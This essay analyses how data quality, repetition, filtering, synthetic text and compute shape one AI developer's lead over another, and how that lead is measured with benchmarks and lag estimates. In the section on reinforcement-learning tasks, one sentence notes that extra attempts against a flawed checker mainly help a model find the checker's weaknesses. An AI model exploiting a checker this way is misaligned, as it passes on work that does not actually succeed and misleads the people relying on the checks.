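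Coefficients and exponents could also move together partly as an artefact of the fitting. Over a short range, a steep curve that starts high looks much like a shallow one that starts low, so a fit can easily confuse the two. Ardalani and colleagues checked this with a more stable fitting method and found the same general trends. The individual values are less certain, since removing exact duplicates lowers the data exponent in the fits above but raises it from 0.195 to 0.209 in another list in the same study. Their results are good evidence that the exponents can change, but much weaker evidence about which treatment improves them.

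### Redundant text

Removing copies still leaves many documents with nearly the same content in different words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this redundancy in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, using over 400 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They grouped similar documents into clusters and measured density, meaning how tightly documents are packed within clusters and how close the clusters are to one another. As they added text, performance improved more and more slowly with dense datasets but at a steadier rate with diverse ones.

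Chen and colleagues describe this by multiplying both terms of the Chinchilla formula by factors that increase as training gets longer. Redundancy then acts much like a worse exponent, since the penalty grows with scale. Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. The formula they print for dense data implies that adding documents reduces total information and so makes a model worse, but their measurements show only slower improvement. They attribute the slowdown partly to redundancy and partly to training small models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla recipe recommends.

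This kind of penalty affects A more. If both companies collect text from the same web, A's additional pages are more likely to repeat what it already has.

### Training on the same text again

A developer that runs short of good text can use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the standard account of this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They counted repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text. If a dataset has U unique tokens and a model goes through it R more times after the first pass, then

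effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

The constant R* sets how quickly text loses value as it is repeated. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text, later ones add less and less, and the total cannot exceed U × (1 + R*).

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that this is still too optimistic. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making as many as 16 passes over the same text. With enough repetition, the loss went up again, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. The cause is overfitting, where a model memorises details of its training text that do not help it predict new text. To account for this, they added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats and N/U is the number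 of parameters per unique token, so repetition hurts larger models more.

This changes how a developer should use its compute. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues used three scaling laws to choose a model size and number of passes over the data, given 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes. Their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and this model had the lowest loss. They also found that much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing large, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent, so the harm from scarce data depends partly on a developer's know-how.

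A developer still has to decide whether to repeat its best text or move on to worse text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, studied this choice at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They scored 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text with two automatic classifiers and sorted it into six tiers, from the best 5 percent to the worst 20 percent. They trained 27 models, with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on different mixtures of these tiers. Their formula adds up the information a model gains from each tier. That information depends on the tier's quality, its number of unique tokens and how often the model has already seen them. In the best fit, a token in one tier carries about 40 percent as much information as a token in the tier above. The gain from repetition also runs out sooner for larger models.

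Liu and colleagues then used the formula to predict the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens, with an average error of 0.15 percent. Even an error this small can matter when comparing mixtures, because the choice of mixture often changes the loss only slightly. For 25 new mixtures at a single model size, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to pick out promising mixtures but not to rank them exactly.

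By their formula, the best mixture has more variety at larger scales, because larger models exhaust the best text. Suppose the developer has a stock of 500 billion tokens. A model with 1.2 billion parameters that trains on 300 billion tokens should take 76 percent of them from the top tier, going through that tier about nine times. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens should take only 40 percent from the top tier and about a fifth from the third, but it still goes through the top tier about 16 times.

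When Liu and colleagues plot loss against information instead of compute, all the mixtures lie close to one curve with a single exponent. The studies may therefore be compatible, because better text may give a fixed advantage as long as there is enough of it, and the penalty that grows with scale may come from running out and having to repeat it. But Ardalani and colleagues used each document only once and still found changes in the exponents, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation unless those changes come from unstable fits.

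A rough calculation suggests that a scarcity of good text would shrink A's advantage over B. At 20 tokens per parameter, B needs about 6 trillion tokens and A about 18 trillion. If both used only the best fifth of ByteDance's 3.7 trillion tokens, B would go through it about 8 times and A about 25 times. With R* set to 15 for illustration, the 2023 formula gives B's training the value of 6.5 passes over fresh text and A's the value of 12.9. A would process 3.2 times as many tokens as B but get only twice as many effective tokens, and the overfitting penalty would reduce its advantage further. Real developers also have code, books and text in other languages, so they would repeat less, but whatever the size of the stock, the developer that needs more tokens runs out of good text first.

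### From small models to frontier models

All these experiments are small compared with A and B. B's 10²⁵ FLOP is more than a million times the compute of the largest noise experiment by Subramanyam and colleagues, nearly 3,000 times that of the largest runs by Ardalani and colleagues, and about 500 times that of the largest model in *InfoLaw*. This gap matters because the crossing curves show that a ranking of datasets can reverse over a much shorter range. Some research suggests that sufficiently large models may need no filter.

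Injected noise is also a poor stand-in for bad web pages. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can learn little from them, true or false, beyond how often each token occurs. Spam, propaganda and copied errors do follow patterns, which a model can learn. They may raise the loss less than random tokens do but harm the model's answers more. Subramanyam and colleagues checked that a document's meaning drifts steadily as they add noise, but this does not show that the noise resembles the faults of real text. The factor of two for halved quality is a reasonable estimate for random corruption but little more than a guess for other faults.

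The form of the law with Q is uncertain too. It adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that the difference in loss between a large and a small model trained on the same text doesn't depend on the text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that this difference varies with the amount of unique text, so the law probably misjudges how much a larger model gains from better text.

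Most of these studies compare treated text with untreated text, or one treatment with another. A and B would both filter and deduplicate, so A's lead depends on how much better one company does this than the other. None of the studies measures that difference between real developers, who train on their own datasets. If the two companies prepare their text about equally well, the correction for noise and duplicates largely cancels out, leaving the scarcity of good text, which hurts A more than B.

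## Checking whether compute or money can make up for poor data

A developer that runs short of good text can train on everything, expecting a large model to learn well despite the worse pages, or it can pay for better text. Both options seem to favor A, which has more compute and probably more money, but each helps A only under certain conditions.

### Training without a filter

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers usually discard nearly all of the archive. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered version, keeps about 1 percent, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with enough compute needs to discard anything.

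Researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and made five filtered copies of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
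| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three tests above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They then trained models of several sizes on every version, for longer and longer, until the loss stopped falling or they ran out of compute. This let them compare the best result each dataset allows, however much compute that takes, whereas most research on filters compares datasets at a fixed budget. They averaged the loss over three collections of cleaned, educational or machine-written text, which should favour the filtered copies.

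With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do as well on it as on text from the four looser filters. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered copies, and larger models got there sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters. The strictest filter had left only 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of strictly filtered text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

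One possible reason is that filters throw out good pages along with bad ones. The English filter removed more than 70 percent of the tokens, and many of those were probably good text in other languages. To test whether models can cope with real junk, Mohri and colleagues made two kinds and added them to the data. One kind was strings of invented words, each made of three to eight random letters. The other was real web pages from outside the sample with their words shuffled.

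Shuffled pages and random strings both harmed the smallest model. But after about 11 billion tokens of training, the model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss when its training text included shuffled pages. The exception was the largest amount, eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and even then the loss was still falling when training stopped. Random strings mostly did some harm, but less to larger models.

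Shuffled pages still contain information, since a page about France will mention Paris whatever the order of its words. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn from shuffled pages while keeping that separate from what it learns from normal sentences, and that a small model lacks the capacity to do both. They proved a version of this for a much simpler, linear model, in which different tasks stop interfering with one another once the model is large enough, provided their inputs are easy to tell apart. Their explanation fits the noise experiments of Subramanyam and colleagues, in which noise harmed the small model's performance on the largest dataset more than their formula predicted.

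An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), found the same reversal in models that match images with captions. It started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that kept the best tenth. When a model trained on 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised its average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, models did better without the filter. By then, models trained with the filter had gone through each remaining pair more than 30 times.

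The best selection of data depends on the training budget. In the shortest runs with image-caption pairs, keeping only the top 10 to 20 percent of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40 percent worked worst. In the longest runs, with 20 times as much training, keeping the top 40 percent worked best and keeping only the top 10 to 20 percent worked worst. Goyal and colleagues attribute this reversal to repetition, and assume that an example's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repeats. Liu and colleagues also found that the best selection depends on the budget for text.

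*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares ways of using a budget of 100 billion training tokens for German text, such as a single pass over broad web text or about 3.6 passes over a carefully filtered core of 28 billion tokens. It favours the filtered core. This is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' findings, because good text loses little of its value when repeated a few times, and the budget was too small for the broad text to match the filtered core.

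### How much compute this would take

The more text there is, the longer a model has to train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens to beat RefinedWeb, three passes over a sample of 2 billion and ten over a sample of 10 billion. Bigger models needed fewer passes, and a model with 80 million parameters never beat RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

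They extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways. One forecast assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they took from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four passes over the text. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP.

The agreement between the two forecasts is less reassuring than it looks, because they arrive at the same compute for models that differ tenfold in size. At six operations per parameter per token, 10³⁰ FLOP with 600 tokens per parameter trains a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes through the whole archive. With four passes, the same compute trains a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The full archive is also 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample, and some of the crossover points behind the forecasts are projections from runs that had not reached them.

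Mohri and colleagues compared their forecast with xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The crossover would take 2,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but a newer estimate, in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, which lowers the factor to a little over 1,000. However, the Astra estimate covers all of its training, while the forecast covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

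How soon a developer could close that gap depends on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take just over four years. But Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 with only about twice the compute, and at that pace the same increase would take almost 12 years. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030, a tenth of what they think is necessary.

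A, with 10²⁶ FLOP, therefore has 10,000 times too little compute, and B has 100,000 times too little, so neither should train on the whole archive. But the forecast only compares RefinedWeb with unfiltered data, and A can loosen its filter long before it has enough compute to stop filtering.

Under the Chinchilla recipe, A would train on 18 trillion tokens, or fewer than five passes through the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. By the 2023 repetition formula (again with R* set to 15), that is worth about as much as fresh text 4.4 times the size of the collection, so strict filtering would barely hurt A. At 600 tokens per parameter, A would train on 100 trillion tokens, or 26 passes, and B on 32 trillion, or eight passes. A could then switch to the looser RefinedWeb rules, which would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the archive, and make only a little over three passes. Its average page would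 be somewhat worse, but scarcity would hurt it less than in the earlier calculation, where A could only repeat the best fifth of one collection.

The total stock of text limits how much data a developer can train on. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At current rates, developers would run out between 2026 and 2032. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* reports that the biggest models already train on tens of trillions of tokens, and that training datasets have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. If that continued, a developer now using 30 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in less than two years. A would reach this limit before B, though neither has reached it at these budgets.

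Some features of the experiments make the case against filtering look stronger than it is. A small random sample contains few duplicates, but the whole archive contains many, and removing duplicates gave the largest savings in Ardalani and colleagues' experiments. Loss may also understate the benefit of filters. Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern on three sets of easy questions, but with much more noise, and they cite other research in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on good text. They did not test post-training or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model to process each token.

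Plausible falsehoods are a bigger worry, because a page that says in good English that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like any other. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough such pages would teach a model the wrong answer, but argue that these pages are rare. They searched the archive for text about exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, for example, an average of 2.8 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The check was brief and relied on subjects with unusual keywords that are easy to search for. False pages may be much more common on topics that attract myths or propaganda.

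They also worked out that, in their simplified model, a filter improves a language model's answer to a factual question only if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the wrong ones. Most quality filters select pages by style or format, so they may not meet this condition. A filter that removes 99 percent of the text may also remove every page about an obscure fact, leaving the language model nothing to learn it from.

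### Buying text and tasks

Money can buy text that is not on the open web. A developer can pay the owner of a newspaper archive or a catalogue of books for a licence to train on it. The fee does not necessarily rise with the size of the model or the compute used to train it. Developers seldom publish what they pay or how much a licensed archive improved a model, so outsiders have difficulty judging the value of these deals. One limitation is that an archive can be small compared with the rest of the training text. An archive of 100 billion tokens would be 1.7 percent of B's training text and 0.6 percent of A's, if both followed the Chinchilla recipe.

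Developers can also pay experts to write new material, such as worked solutions, corrections of a model's answers or examples of a good legal memo. This is far too slow and expensive for the main part of training. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and writes 500 words an hour, or roughly 670 tokens. A billion tokens would cost about $150 million, and the 6 trillion that B needs would cost about $900 billion, more than the four biggest technology companies expected to spend on AI in 2026. Expert writing makes sense only where a small amount of text can improve a model substantially, mainly in post-training.

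A third thing to buy is tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a setting to work in and a program that checks the result. In an example from the essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, the model tries to fix a reported bug in a software project, and the project's own tests show whether it succeeded. Public code is an unusually rich source of such problems, with about 500 million accepted changes a year on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Experimental science is a much poorer source, because checking a claim often means doing the experiment, and published papers leave out most of the failed attempts that led to the result.

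*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* goes further and attributes most of AI's progress in mathematics to better datasets. This is an informed opinion, not the result of a controlled experiment. But there are signs that good tasks can be scarcer than compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI pushed GPT-5's post-training as far as it could in the time available. More post-training would have required data OpenAI did not have, or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run.

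A developer can run out of tasks before it runs out of compute. By a rough calculation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of B's budget. This assumes about two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. Even if the attempts were ten times as long, B would use only a twentieth of its compute.

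A's extra compute helps more on very hard tasks. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare successful attempts with failed ones, so the model learns little or nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, B has a 6 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while A has a 47 percent chance in 640. A can therefore learn from problems that are too hard for B, provided that somebody has written them and the checker is reliable. If the checker accepts wrong solutions, more attempts mainly give the model more chances to find the checker's weaknesses.

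### Making text with a model

The cheapest way to get more text is to have a model write it, but without guidance a model tends to repeat itself. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes a quick test in which Claude wrote four short stories about a historic event, and three of them were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. The essay recommends giving the model a source for its facts, such as an encyclopedia article. It also recommends checking the output with a program where possible and discarding what fails.

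The most common way to make synthetic data from a source text is to rewrite web pages. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) rewrites each page several times in the style of a Wikipedia article and trains on a mix of originals and rewrites. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the typical original. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests different instructions, rewriting models and source texts. Each test trains a new model on 21 billion tokens of mixed text and measures its factual knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning. The researchers used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

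Rewriting takes little compute compared with training. To rewrite a trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters has to read them all and write about a trillion more. That takes roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 percent of B's budget and 0.3 percent of A's. The share of chip time is higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but it is still within B's budget. A's advantage is that it can use a stronger model for the rewriting. But rewriting doesn't create new facts, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that its benefit levels off sooner for larger models, so A gains less from each further version of the same page.

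The main objection to training on machine-written text is model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines this as the decline in performance when each generation of models trains on more and more output from earlier ones. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, because a model that produces a limited amount of text will leave some of them out, and they will then be missing from the next model's training data.

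Whether collapse happens depends largely on what the developer does with the original data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes between Replace, in which each generation trains only on the output of the last, and Accumulate, in which new output is added to all the earlier data. For example, suppose a model estimates people's average height from n measurements with variance σ². Its estimate has a random error with variance σ²/n. The model then generates n heights that vary around its estimate, and the next model trains on those.

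Under Replace, every generation adds a new error of the same size, so after t generations

variance of the error = t × σ²/n

Under Accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data, which shrinks its error by a factor of t and the variance by a factor of t². The total is then

variance of the error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²/n

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its original value under Replace and 1.6 times under Accumulate, although only 1 percent of the accumulated data is real. (For simplicity, this keeps the spread of heights constant. Under Replace, the spread tends to shrink as well, and very tall and very short people disappear from the data.)

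Language is much more complicated than an average, and researchers disagree about how far the reassuring result extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that accumulating data keeps errors bounded in simple models, but also an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed shares of human text are not enough and that developers need more of it than earlier work implied. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the most alarming result, a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. It also reports the objection that many of the catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training methods.

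Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions differ and counts it as collapse if a model does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulated synthetic text can cause collapse even if the model never gets worse from one generation to the next. In the 0.1 percent result, too, the model stops gaining from additional data but doesn't necessarily get worse. The lack of gains would matter more to A, which is paying for additional data, than to B.

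Selection can also keep the errors from building up. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists studies in which a second model scores the generated text and lets only good samples through, or in which expert rules correct samples before reuse. These safeguards matter even to developers that generate no text themselves, because a developer that trains on everything now trains on AI-written articles too. Parekh cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that such articles passed half of all new English web articles in late 2024 before levelling off. The archive that Mohri and colleagues used ends before 2023 and probably contains few of them, and fluent machine-written mistakes resemble the Copenhagen example much more than they resemble shuffled words. Older crawls avoid most of this problem, and B can use them as easily as A because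 Common Crawl is public.

### When A gains and when B does

To see how better data changes A's lead, suppose a developer finds text from which models learn twice as much per token, at every scale. By the Chinchilla formula, this has the same effect as doubling the developer's compute.

| Who has the better text | A's lead in loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.043 |
| Only B | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.039 |
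| Only A | 0.053 |

If only B has the better text, A's lead shrinks by about a third. B could get better text by selecting it more skilfully, but not merely by using a standard filter such as DCLM-Baseline, because the code is public and A can use it too. B also needs less text, so it can filter more strictly than A. This advantage is small when both follow the Chinchilla recipe and larger when both train small models on huge amounts of text.

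If both companies had to train on the same mixture of good pages and recognisable junk, B would suffer more, because A's larger model would have more capacity to keep the two apart. But the experiments show this effect only in models with millions of parameters. B's model would have tens or hundreds of billions, though it would also have far more junk to absorb.

When the pool of text is small, selection becomes unnecessary with much less compute. The ten passes over 10 billion tokens that a billion-parameter model needed took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of B's budget. For a language or specialised field with only that much text, both companies could probably keep everything, and B's skill at selecting would matter little. For the web as a whole, A would need about 10³⁰ FLOP before it could ignore selection, and B would lose selection as a way to compete only if it was still far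 behind A at that point.

Exclusive data favours A more clearly. The same improvement lowers B's loss by more than A's (0.015 against 0.010), because B has more left to learn. But A would have to buy another 10²⁶ FLOP to match it with compute, and B only another 10²⁵, so A can justify paying up to ten times as much for the data. The data increases A's lead only if it is large or relevant enough to improve the whole model, which few archives are. The owner also has to refuse all other buyers, and A has to compensate it for those lost sales. If the owner sells to everyone, the lead shrinks slightly, as in the row where both have the better text. Even if only A has the data, rivals may still benefit from it by learning from the answers of a model trained on it.

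The closest real case to Developer A is xAI. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 trained on more text than any model before it, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame weaker training methods, so the extra text was not necessarily poor. Still, the case shows that a developer can have the largest known compute budget and the largest stock of text without gaining a clear lead.

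## Measuring the lead

Researchers measure a lead in two ways. They can compare the leader's and the follower's scores on the same day, which gives a difference in points, or work out how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which gives a lag in months. News reports usually quote months, but the figure depends heavily on the method. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was five weeks to more than five months behind the frontier, depending on the index.

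Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. This comparison suits A and B fairly well because the best open-weight models tend to come from companies with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ it estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a higher ECI score than Kimi K2.5, which came out 173 days later. The extra compute therefore coincided with a lead of less than six months, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the companies' methods also differed.

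### Converting months into points

The speed of progress connects the two measures:

difference in points ≈ lag in years × points gained per year

A four-month lag equals 5 points at the current pace of about 15 ECI points a year, up from less than 3 at the slower pace before April 2024. A follower that stays four months behind therefore falls further behind in ability when progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged that Kimi K3 trailed by fewer months than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

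Some researchers measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Horizons grow by doubling, so a lag corresponds to a ratio:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon ≈ 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of 4.4 months and task horizons that double every 5.5 months, the leader can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as a follower can. If horizons double every four months, the same lag lets the leader handle tasks 2.1 times as long.

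Converting points to months is also a good way to check a claim. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 15 points a year, however, 8 points equal more than six months.

The discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model's score itself to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, which fits the 8 points. Their earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

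### Choosing the dates

Models improve in jumps because developers release them weeks or months apart, so one company's lag behind another depends on when and how it is measured. Suppose B releases a model every four months, and each one matches what A offered two months before. B's lag is two months on release day and grows to six months just before the next release, with an average of four.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from each open-weight release back to the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. He used scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Other major releases were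 between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind on their first day.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. To learn how long its present lead will last, the leader needs a forecast. scaling01 (2026) calculated both a lag and a forecast in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On a preliminary ECI score, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, depending on whether the count started from the closest American model above it or below it. Lines fitted to each country's earlier models gave a lag of 6.1 months. Using the same lines, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. The forecast is less certain than the lags because it assumes that both trends continue.

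### Current measurements

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, published an estimate in September 2026 that agrees with Epoch AI's four months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted curves to METR's time horizons and found that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The estimate may rest on few tests of recent open-weight models. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, noted that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. That model performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old by then.

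Government institutes mostly find longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then scaled ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within a day of it, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

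*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. On one of the networks, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

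Results for two models that several groups tested show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and a separate assessment by CAISI (2026) gives two more results for the model.

| Model | Test | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
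| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests | CAISI | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | All fields together | CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | UK AISI | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (preliminary) | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

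Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differ partly because scaling01 counted from the announcement and Raschka from the release of the parameters, but mostly because they use different tests. Programming and tool-use tests, on which Kimi K3 does especially well, make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. It did much worse at hacking, a difference that a single number for the lag hides. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

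### Comparing models across several years

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to using one set of benchmarks for models from different years. They argue that every benchmark is useful only for a particular period. Its makers design it to separate the models of the day, but developers then improve their scores until most models do well and the benchmark can no longer separate them. A benchmark designed for recent models is too hard to separate older ones. As yaroslavvb notes, models from 2023 all score so low on the current Intelligence Index that their order is mostly noise.

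Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and use different tests for each. In every era, one closed developer jumped ahead and open-weight models later caught up with that first model, taking about half as long as in the era before. *How far behind are open models* concludes nearly the opposite, that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same threshold, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

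Both findings can be correct, because catching up with the first model of an era is different from keeping up with all the closed models that follow. The objection to a single set of tests is sound, but Cloutier and colleagues' alternative also has weaknesses. It gives only three catch-up times, one for each era, and the researchers chose the tests partly by personal taste. Statistical methods such as Epoch AI's avoid some of the problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is, so models from different years can be placed on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

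### How often first place changes hands

One closed developer's lead over another is much shorter. Epoch AI's list of scores and release dates shows which developer had the highest ECI score from April 2025 until 28 May 2026.

| Took first place | Developer | Model | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.3 | 84 |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 29 |
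| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | at least 84 |

First place changed hands at least six times in 407 days. OpenAI held it for 341 of those days and regained it within a month each time it lost it. xAI, with the largest known training run at the time, held it for 29 days, until OpenAI overtook it using roughly an eighth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

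Several of these changes in first place may be noise. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while a typical model's margin of error runs from about 3 points below its score to 8 above. Only Gemini 3 Pro took first place by more than 3 points.

At the end of May 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were 2.7, 3.2 and 4.2 points behind OpenAI's best. At 15 points a year, those gaps equal about two to three and a half months. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model, was almost 8 points behind, or about six months.

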